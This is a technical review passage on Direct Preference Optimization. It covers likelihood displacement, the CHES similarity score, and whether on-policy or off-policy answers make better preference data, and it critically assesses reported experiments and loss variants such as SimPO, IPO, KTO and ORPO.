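$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\big[\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)\big] \propto \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

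The second expression is never negative, so the step widens the gap between the answers or leaves it unchanged. The first is negative whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. Lowering the rejected answer's probability then lowers the chosen answer's probability too.

Displacement happens because answers share parameters. If each answer had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's and leave the rest alone, so the chosen answer would always become more likely.

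The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so any probability that some answers lose must go to others. Tajwar and colleagues found that most of what a rejected answer loses goes to answers that were already likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* describes a related result by Ren and Sutherland, the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected answers concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M, a small open model, was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen and rejected answers could both become less likely while the separation between them improved. The probability moved to outputs in which the model was already confident.

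### Preferring "No" to "Never"

The answers that gain probability can also mean the opposite of the chosen one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment* with a training set of one prompt and two one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen words and then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts and averaged the largest fall in the chosen word's probability.

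| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |

The last row shows the largest fall in probability, but the fall is harmless because the model only switched to other ways of writing "yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, as in the other three rows.

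Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary for displacement, since it occurred in this experiment with one training example and one token per answer, even without SFT. It also occurred with the IPO loss.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the embedding and the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

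In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number measures how affirmative a word is and the second how common it is. "No" has the vector (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Adding that to the hidden embedding changes the score of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +3. The score of "No" falls less than that of "Never", so the loss improves, but "Yes" gains the most. Because "Never" is a stronger refusal than "No", moving the embedding away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement.

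### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter as well, because the model produces a new one at each token. Razin and colleagues add up those for the chosen answer to get a vector $H_w$, and those for the rejected answer to get $H_l$. They then compute the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

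This is the condition for displacement from the gradient above, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly and the chosen one should lose more probability. The score is specific to each model, and computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

To test it, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by their scores and ran DPO separately on five sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in sets with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring set. This ordering of the sets held for all three models they tried, and they report similar findings on AlpacaFarm. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure proposed earlier, did not predict displacement. The model can represent two answers quite differently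 even when they share most of their words.

The similarity score partly reflects answer length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often the longer one. Some of the score's success may therefore come from length rather than similarity. When Razin and colleagues filtered data, they used a version of the score that corrects for length.

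### Safety training that reduced refusals

Their main experiment used DPO to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They took the requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had each model write two answers to every request. An AI judge sorted the answers into refusals and non-refusals. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model ranked answers of the same type.

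These pairs were on-policy, and whenever a pair contained one refusal and one non-refusal, the refusal was labeled as the chosen answer. But both models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of prompts the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal had made refusals in general less likely.

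Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores and trained again from the start, and the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. The pairs with low scores tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, lowered the refusal rate.

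A model that refused every request would also get a perfect score on this test, so the test doesn't measure whether the filtered models stayed helpful. The result does qualify the case for on-policy data, because a model that samples twice from a narrow range of answers will often produce two that are nearly the same. The preference label then carries little information, but training on the pair can still harm the model. Developers can probably avoid much of this by sampling more answers and pairing the best with the worst.

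### Four combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers

Displacement should do more damage in mathematics than in chat, because few answers to a mathematics problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point and cites several papers that found DPO tends to weaken a model's mathematics and reasoning.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) studied how the source of each answer affects the problem in *3D-Properties*. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, DPO's degradation into only suppressing rejected answers, and the dispersion of probability to answers outside the dataset.

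They explain all three by the gradient of the loss with respect to each answer's probability, which is larger for the rejected answer by a factor of $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the factor is 100, and it keeps growing as the rejected answer becomes less likely. They contrast this with reward models, where the gradients with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite.

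The comparison should use DPO's log-probabilities, because they correspond to a reward model's scores. DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite, just as a reward model's are with respect to its two scores. A huge gradient on a tiny probability does not mean a huge change to the network, because halving a tiny probability takes only a tiny absolute change. Shared parameters better explain why the chosen answer's probability falls. Yan and colleagues also cite them, noting that the two answers often have many tokens in common.

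The experiments don't depend on the derivation. The toy model is a small neural network that assigns probabilities to ten possible answers for each of four prompts. Four answers are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the training data. The chosen and rejected answers each start with a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the chosen answers became more likely at first and then lost part of that gain, while the two unseen answers became more likely. Stopping early would have avoided that loss.

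The researchers imitated off-policy data by lowering an answer's starting probability to 0.02, and they tried all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers. When both answers were on-policy, the best answer's probability peaked highest, at around 0.6, and the unseen answers gained very little probability.

The researchers then tested the same four combinations on two real models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B. For the on-policy answers, the model being trained wrote eight solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset, and GPT-4, which could see the reference solution, picked the best and the worst. Removing problems on which all eight solutions were equally good or bad left 5,826 pairs. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B. Each score below is the share of test solutions that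 GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over MATH and a second mathematics benchmark.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the theory well. On-policy pairs raised its score by 4.9 points, while fully off-policy pairs lowered it by 5.4. Pairing a correct reference solution against the model's own mistake, which is common practice, raised the score by less than a point.

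The larger 33B model fits this pattern much less well. Fully off-policy pairs raised its score by 2.1 points, close to the 3.0 points from on-policy pairs. If full marks and near-full marks both count, the two are nearly tied, at 54.6% and 54.8%. Yan and colleagues conclude that off-policy data degrades DPO, but for the 33B model the evidence suggests that mixed pairs are the worse choice.

Another weakness of mixed pairs is that the policy can learn to tell the two answers apart by style instead of correctness, because different writers supplied them. The four combinations also differ in quality, since GPT-4 compared the on-policy solutions with one another, whereas the off-policy labels depended only on who wrote the answer. The experiment supports using the model's own solutions, but it can't separate displacement from these other causes. Yan and colleagues report that the rejected answers'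 probability fell most slowly with fully on-policy pairs, which is consistent with their account.

### Changing the loss to protect the chosen answer

The obvious remedy for the falling probability of chosen answers is to add an SFT term, which directly rewards raising it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* trained with such a term and found little decline. It did not train without the term, so the decline might have been small even without it.

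Yan and colleagues instead used separate values of beta for chosen and rejected answers, and lowered the one for rejected answers to slow the fall in their probability. On a poetry task, with beta for chosen answers at 0.1, lowering beta for rejected answers improved results until it reached about 0.08. Lowering it further made them worse.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a loss, SquaredPO, that holds a chosen answer more tightly to the reference model the further its probability falls. The paper also tracked individual chosen answers through four passes over the data. Under plain DPO, 99.63% of those that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. In this experiment at least, the log-probabilities after one pass of DPO would have been enough to identify the answers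 that would keep losing probability.

A higher probability for the chosen answer is still not the same as a better model. Checking that requires comparing the outputs of models trained with different losses on the same pairs. Several variants of DPO recur in these comparisons:

- SimPO drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and requires the chosen one to lead by a target margin.
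- CPO also drops the reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer.
- ORPO adds an SFT term too, but compares the odds of the answers, meaning each probability divided by one minus itself.
- KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

Like the DPO and IPO losses, the SimPO loss depends only on a difference between the two answers, so it also permits displacement. The SFT term in CPO and ORPO counteracts displacement.

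### Variants compared on the same pairs

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with four losses from three starting points. The ranking of the losses on GSM8K depended on the starting point.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.7 | 27.9 |
| Pretrained only | 36.0 | 19.9 | 42.2 | 34.2 |
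| Mistral's own instruction-tuned model | 33.6 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 38.5 |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently beats the other methods. In the table, it leads clearly from the first two starting points but not from the third, where IPO has the best MT-Bench score, 7.60 against 7.51 for both KTO and DPO. More importantly, they used a beta of 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method, but the same beta has a different effect in each loss, and IPO did badly at 0.1 in the experiments on Arena votes. KTO's lead may therefore come from its loss or from settings that happened to suit it.

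A larger comparison has a similar limitation. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on their own solutions to GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the study compared DPO with 19 variants, using five runs each, and no variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. DPO averaged 49.8%, while SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%.

"Not significantly better" is a weaker finding here than it sounds. Li made 19 comparisons, so each had to pass a strict threshold, and DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five runs per method, the test could easily miss a gain of one or two points. A bug also fed the data to every run in the same order, and 12 of the 20 methods finished all five runs with identical losses. After fixing the bug, Li retrained some of the models with three runs each. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%,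 a difference several times larger than the spread between runs.

The two best variants in the main comparison were ORPO, at 53.9%, and DPOP, at 53.6%. Both losses help keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. Neither variant passed the threshold, so this is only weak evidence that displacement hurts performance in mathematics.

SimPO's result probably owes a lot to its settings. The loss is

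$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the target margin. Li set beta to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. To reach that target, the average log-probability per token would have to differ by 5 between the answers, which would make a typical token in the rejected answer about 150 times less likely than one in the chosen answer. Ordinary training pairs come nowhere near this, so the loss keeps pushing at almost full strength even on pairs that the policy already ranks well.

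With the same settings at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%. Li attributes part of this reversal to formatting, because the benchmark's strict scoring rejects correct answers in the wrong format. Under more lenient scoring, SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to less than one.

### What remains after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses, tuning each separately over at least six values of beta and four learning rates. They moved the SFT term out of ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, into a separate stage before preference training, and gave both methods a beta. All eight policies therefore started from the same SFT model and trained on the same pairs.

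On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 36% after SFT. Preference training raised it to between 90% and 93% with seven of the eight losses, and to 87% with the eighth, ASFT. Nearly all the improvement on this task came from preference training itself rather than the choice of loss.

Differences appeared when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts.

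| Loss | Compares the two answers directly? | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Yes | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Yes | 20.9% |
| IPO | Yes | 19.1% |
| DPO | Yes | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | No | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | No | 15.2% |
| NCA | No | 15.1% |
| ASFT | No | 13.5% |

The margins of error are about two points either way, so the order within the top four means little. But the losses that compare the two answers all did better than those that mainly push each answer's own score up or down. The same difference appeared with Mistral 7B, though not clearly with the 3B model.

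The bottom four losses all reward a higher score for the chosen answer in its own right, so they should resist displacement, but they did worse. This counts against the view that displacement holds DPO back. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such losses waste capacity by continuing to train on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues also think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable.

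In an earlier experiment with the same 8B model, adding an SFT term to ORPO lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%, to 13.4%. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave the SFT term at least as much weight as the preference term, so a smaller weight might have lowered the win rate less.

Tuning mattered more than most choices of loss. Adjusting beta raised ASFT's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5. On Reddit summaries, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points. A new loss with carefully chosen settings can therefore easily beat an old one with default settings, even if the two are equally good.

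A gain from new data can also be mistaken for a gain from a better loss. In Li's experiment with the 1.5B model, SFT scored 54.4% and DPO scored 49.1%, but SFT used the benchmark's reference solutions while DPO used the model's own. An online reinforcement learning method scored 58.0%, but it differed from DPO in both its loss and its use of fresh answers. Zhou and colleagues tested the two changes separately, and plain DPO on new pairs did much better than a reweighted loss on the old ones.

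Razin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between changing the loss and changing the data to address displacement. When they trained the two chat models on the full set of refusal pairs with an added SFT term, the refusal rates no longer fell. Plain DPO on the filtered pairs raised the rates further, with only 5% of the data.

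## When another model's answers work better

Most of the evidence so far favours training on the model's own answers, but some of those tests put other models' answers at a disadvantage. In *CroCo*, the outside answers used to train a 9-billion-parameter model came from a model with 3 billion parameters. A developer who downloads UltraFeedback or samples from a large open model often gets much better answers than the model being trained could write.

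### Two rounds of training in four orders

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, gave three models two rounds of DPO and tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SFT and RLHF. The Zephyr model was the pre-DPO version, which is Mistral-7B after SFT on the UltraChat dialogue dataset. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no fine-tuning, so the researchers first gave it the same SFT.

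The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy wrote two answers to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. Each round was one pass through the data at a beta of 0.01, with the policy from the start of the round as the reference model. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
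|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own answers than from UltraFeedback, three times as much in the first round. Zephyr gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback in the first round and only 5.6 from its own answers. After a round on UltraFeedback, though, Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on UltraFeedback first and its own answers second, and 22.2% in the opposite order.

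With Phi-2, on-policy data lowered the win rate below its starting point. These differences are small, though. On 805 prompts, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. The direction is more convincing than any single gap, because UltraFeedback did better from all three starting points, both with Phi-2 and with two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, whose win rates were also very low.

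None of this contradicts the coverage argument, since a dataset from other models may cover good answers better than a weak policy does.

### Diverse pairs first, good answers later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy has learned little about what the labeller prefers and benefits from diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good answers and benefits from high-quality pairs.

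To separate the effect of these properties from the effect of who wrote the answers, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write both answers in a third set of pairs and trained Zephyr on it. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr but better than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama answer to UltraFeedback's chosen answer 58.8% of the time, after correction for length.

| Zephyr's gain from | First round | Second round, after UltraFeedback |
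|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's answers | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3's answers | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Its own answers | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, training on better answers helped Zephyr no more than training on its own. This is good evidence that answer quality isn't the only thing that matters, but weaker evidence that diversity matters. Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long answer paired with a short one counts as diverse. UltraFeedback's answers also usually come from two models of unequal strength, whereas Llama-3 wrote both answers in its pairs. Zephyr may have learned more from UltraFeedback because the labels marked larger differences in quality.

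Another problem with the second column is that both rounds used all of UltraFeedback's prompts, so the second UltraFeedback round apparently repeated the pairs Zephyr had just trained on. That alone could explain much of the drop from 12.7 points to 3.0. Zephyr gained 8.5 points from UltraFeedback in the second round when the first round had used its own answers instead.

The second-round lead of Zephyr's own answers over Llama-3's also depends on the length correction. Without it, the win rates were 36.9% and 37.0%.

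### Locating the boundary

Sun and colleagues propose a way to choose the data before training on it:

1. Sample two answers from the current policy to each of about 2,000 prompts.
2. Take the two answers to the same prompt from the off-policy dataset.
3. Have the labeller compare each policy answer with each dataset answer, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the dataset's answers win more often, train on the dataset. Otherwise, train on the policy's own answers.

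They estimate the cost at 3.2% of one pass of DPO training on the full dataset.

The procedure comes from an argument about distributions. Sun and colleagues define an ideal distribution of answers, $\pi_G$, by

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes an answer's probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, so an answer with a reward higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The best source of pairs would be the one closest to $\pi_G$, but nobody can compute that distance, so Sun and colleagues count how often each source ranks two answers in the same order as $\pi_G$. They assume that the policy finds its own answers more likely than the dataset's, and that the dataset's generators find theirs more likely than the policy's. The policy's ranking then matches that of $\pi_G$ exactly when the labeller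 prefers the policy's answer, so the calculation reduces to counting how often each source's answer wins. This measure is rough because two distributions can rank every pair the same way and still be far apart.

The scores below give the share of comparisons that the policy's own answers won. (The paper's caption defines the score as the dataset's share, but that contradicts both the algorithm and the results.)

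| Starting point | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| After a round on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| After a round on its own answers | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The rule is to use the policy's own answers when the score is above 0.5. It picked the better source from 14 of the 15 starting points. Scoring each model only once, before DPO, would also have given the right choice 14 times, because only Zephyr's score ever crosses 0.5. Rescoring Zephyr does correct the choice that mattered most, after the UltraFeedback round, when its own answers did 9.5 points better. The rule fails after a round on Zephyr's own answers, when it selects its own answers again even though UltraFeedback did 3.1 points better.

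Sun and colleagues attribute that failure to the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred to UltraFeedback's chosen answers only 46% of the time. That is a harder comparison than PairRM's, which included the rejected answers, but the two judges may also have disagreed, and the rule can't be more reliable than the labeller it uses.

The rule also mostly worked with SLiC-HF, another method of training on preference pairs. The exception was Llama-3 after a round of training on UltraFeedback. The rule favoured the model's own answers, but training on them cut the win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

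Sun and colleagues define each stage by which data works better, so the stages describe the results rather than predict them. The boundary rule does make predictions, but it measures whose answers the labeller prefers, not how far training has progressed. They acknowledge that one policy can be in both stages at once, given two different datasets or labellers. The rule is therefore probably better understood as a check on relative answer quality.

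### Better answers or closer ones

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *InCo-DPO* that another model's answers can work better mainly because of their quality. They began with Mistral-Base, an SFT version of Mistral-7B much like Sun and colleagues' Zephyr. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five answers from Mistral-Base and five from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times as large. They scored the answers with the reward model ArmoRM and paired the best and worst from each source. Training Mistral-Base with DPO on Qwen's pairs gave a clearly higher win rate than training it on its own pairs.

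This fits Zephyr's first-round gain from UltraFeedback, but not its gain from Llama-3's answers, which was no larger than the gain from its own answers. The conflict might arise because Qwen2.5-72B is a much stronger generator than Llama-3-8B, or because the best and worst of five answers differ more than two random ones do.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite order with stronger policies. The table below includes their method, InCo-DPO. "Closeness" is the normalised weight from the weighted form of DPO, and is about 1 for answers the policy might well have written.

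| Policy and data | Average reward | Closeness | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before DPO | – | – | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen's answers | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| Its own answers | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| InCo-DPO | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, before DPO | – | – | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen's answers | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Its own answers | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
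| InCo-DPO | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

The reversal is too small to mean much for Llama-3, but for Gemma-2 it is larger and depends on which model wrote the answers. Training on answers from Llama-3.3-70B gave 65.9% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as Qwen's, but answers from Athene-70B gave only 57.2%. With the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, Qwen's answers and the policy's own gave nearly equal results, at 50.7% and 50.4%.

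Wang and colleagues suggest that distant answers harm Mistral-Base less because it has had little training after pretraining. A simpler possibility is that Gemma-2 had less to gain from Qwen's answers, because its own scored only slightly lower, while Mistral-Base's scored far lower.

These results also test the boundary rule on new cases. ArmoRM gave Qwen's answers a higher average reward than either policy's own, so a rule based on the labeller's preferences would probably have chosen Qwen's. Yet both policies did slightly better without Qwen's answers. The rule may work when one source is much better than the other, but fail when the two are close in quality and one is far from the policy.

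*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, argues that distance matters because DPO can't learn from answers the reference model would almost never write. According to the paper, as the reference probability, which is the denominator of the implicit reward, approaches zero, the reward goes to infinity and the gradient vanishes. This can't be true at the start of training, when every log-ratio is 0 and even a pair containing such unlikely answers gets the usual weight of 0.5.

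A weaker version of the argument holds, because a pair can lose nearly all its weight while the policy would still practically never write the chosen answer. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the chosen answer's log-probability is 100 below that of a typical answer from the policy. Once training has widened the difference between the log-ratios to 50, the margin is 5 and the pair's weight is below 0.01. Even if the whole change came from raising the chosen answer, its log-probability would still be 50 below that of a typical answer. The policy can still learn general traits from the answer, such as its structure or level of detail, and Mistral-Base presumably did.

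### Borrowing the opening words

InCo-DPO is meant to produce high-quality answers that stay close to what the policy would normally write. The stronger model writes only the first two, four or eight tokens of an answer, and the policy writes the rest. Wang and colleagues sample from the policy with less randomness, which keeps its continuation closer to its usual output. They generate five answers this way, score them, and pair the best with the worst.

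The method assumes that good openings lead to good answers. In Llama-3's answers, the reward for the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the reward for the whole answer, though this figure is inflated because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens. The method still worked as intended. For Gemma-2, it raised the average reward from 0.147 to 0.150, close to Qwen's 0.151, and hardly reduced closeness. Extending the opening past about 10 tokens added little reward. Past 50 tokens, the reward began to fall, while closeness kept declining.

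The policy can also rewrite Qwen's complete answers in its own words. For Gemma-2, the rewritten answers had a reward as high as Qwen's but a closeness of only 0.68. Plain DPO on them reached 68.4%, no better than DPO on Gemma-2's own answers. The weighted form of DPO reached 75.7% on the rewritten answers, compared with 73.1% on InCo-DPO's answers. The rewritten answers evidently contained useful information that plain DPO didn't extract.

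The comparison somewhat favours InCo-DPO, because Wang and colleagues searched over opening lengths and learning rates for it but used published settings for the on-policy runs. This difference in tuning might explain part of the 2.5- and 3.5-point gains on AlpacaEval 2. It is less likely to explain the gain with prompts from HelpSteer2, where Gemma-2 scored 64.0% with InCo-DPO and 56.7% with its own answers.

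In one of the paper's examples, the policy declined to describe a specific event, but when given the opening "A few years ago", it described one in detail and received a higher reward. An opening that prevents an unhelpful refusal could also prevent a justified one. The benchmarks don't measure this risk, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of safety data as a limitation.

### Mathematics, writing and mixed data

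In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose that the best source depends on the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with DPO, changing only the data, which was either UltraFeedback's answers or the model's own. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets of answers.

Li and Khashabi then divided AlpacaEval 2 by type of prompt. For Llama-3.1, on-policy data gave a win rate 5.7 points higher than off-policy data in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding. Off-policy data was ahead by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. They conclude that on-policy data suits tasks with a correct answer, while off-policy data suits tasks where people may reasonably prefer different answers. Answer length did not explain the difference.

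The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 805 prompts fall into 16 categories, an average of about 50 each. On 50 prompts, a win rate near 27% has a standard error of roughly 6 points, about as large as the biggest of these differences. The mathematics and coding scores also come from an AI judge that compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, so they don't directly measure correctness. Lanchantin and colleagues did measure correctness directly in mathematics, but they compared a policy's old answers with its new ones, not one model's answers with another's.

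If each source has its own strengths, combining the sources should help. SimpleMix draws half of the pairs from each and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Every run below used the same number of pairs, and the scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| On-policy : off-policy | Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
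| Before DPO | 8.5 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| 0 : 100 | 14.2 | 27.9 | 14.7 | 24.8 |
| 50 : 50 | 20.6 | 29.4 | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| 100 : 0 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.1 |

Li and Khashabi also tried other proportions on UltraFeedback, and equal shares worked best for both models. A developer can generate the on-policy half in one batch before training instead of sampling throughout, an option that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also describes.

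The paper reports that mixing gains 6.03 points on average over using one source, but that figure matches the average for Tülu 3 alone. The average gain is about 3.0 points for Llama-3.1 and about 4.5 for the two models together. The reported lead of 3.05 points over two more complicated ways of combining the sources also matches the Tülu 3 average, and the average lead across both models is about 2.4 points. Mixing still leads in all four columns and on average across eight other benchmarks.

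It is less clear that mixing works by combining the strengths of both sources. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Tülu 3 fell from 63.7 to 58.8 after training on UltraFeedback's answers and to 58.7 after training on its own, but it scored 63.6 after training on the mixture. It would be strange for two sources that each lower the score by about five points to barely change it when combined. With HelpSteer2, neither source reduced the score. Some of the single-source runs may have gone badly, and Li and Khashabi say they could not search all the settings.

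They also tested whether mixing helps because it makes the answers more varied. Sampling Llama-3.1's own answers with more randomness gave win rates of 26.2% to 26.9%, and prompting it for different answers gave 21.4%, compared with 29.4% for the mixture. These varied answers received much lower rewards, so the test shows that variety doesn't make up for poor quality, but variety could still help when quality is held constant.

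Quality also mattered most when they filtered UltraFeedback before training. They kept between 10% and 50% of the pairs, selecting those with the highest total reward, the highest probability under the policy, the largest difference in reward or the least similar answers. Selecting by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. The probability measure again sums over tokens, so it favours short answers and is a poor test of whether closeness to the policy matters. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal number of on-policy pairs worked better than the unfiltered mixture.

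### Separating stage, quality and task

The three explanations overlap because answer quality changed along with the source in all of these experiments. The boundary rule reduces the stage of training to a comparison of quality. Task type may also matter because of quality, since UltraFeedback includes answers from weak older models, which Llama-3.1 can probably outdo more easily in mathematics and coding than in creative writing. Li and Khashabi could check this by comparing the two sources' rewards within each category.

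Something besides answer quality must affect the results. Llama-3's answers improved Zephyr less in the first round than UltraFeedback's did, even though Llama-3's were better, which suggests that the contrast within a pair matters. Gemma-2 did slightly worse with Qwen's answers than with its own, even though Qwen's scored higher, which suggests that the answers' distance from the policy matters too. For now, the simplest explanation is that outside answers help when they are so much better than the policy's own that the gain outweighs the harm from this distance.

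An experiment that controls for answer quality would separate the explanations. A researcher could take an SFT model and a copy that has had one round of DPO, and build two sets of preference pairs for each, one from its own answers and one from a stronger model's. The chosen answers would need the same rewards in both sets, as would the rejected answers. The tests would include mathematics problems with checkable answers and writing tasks judged by people.

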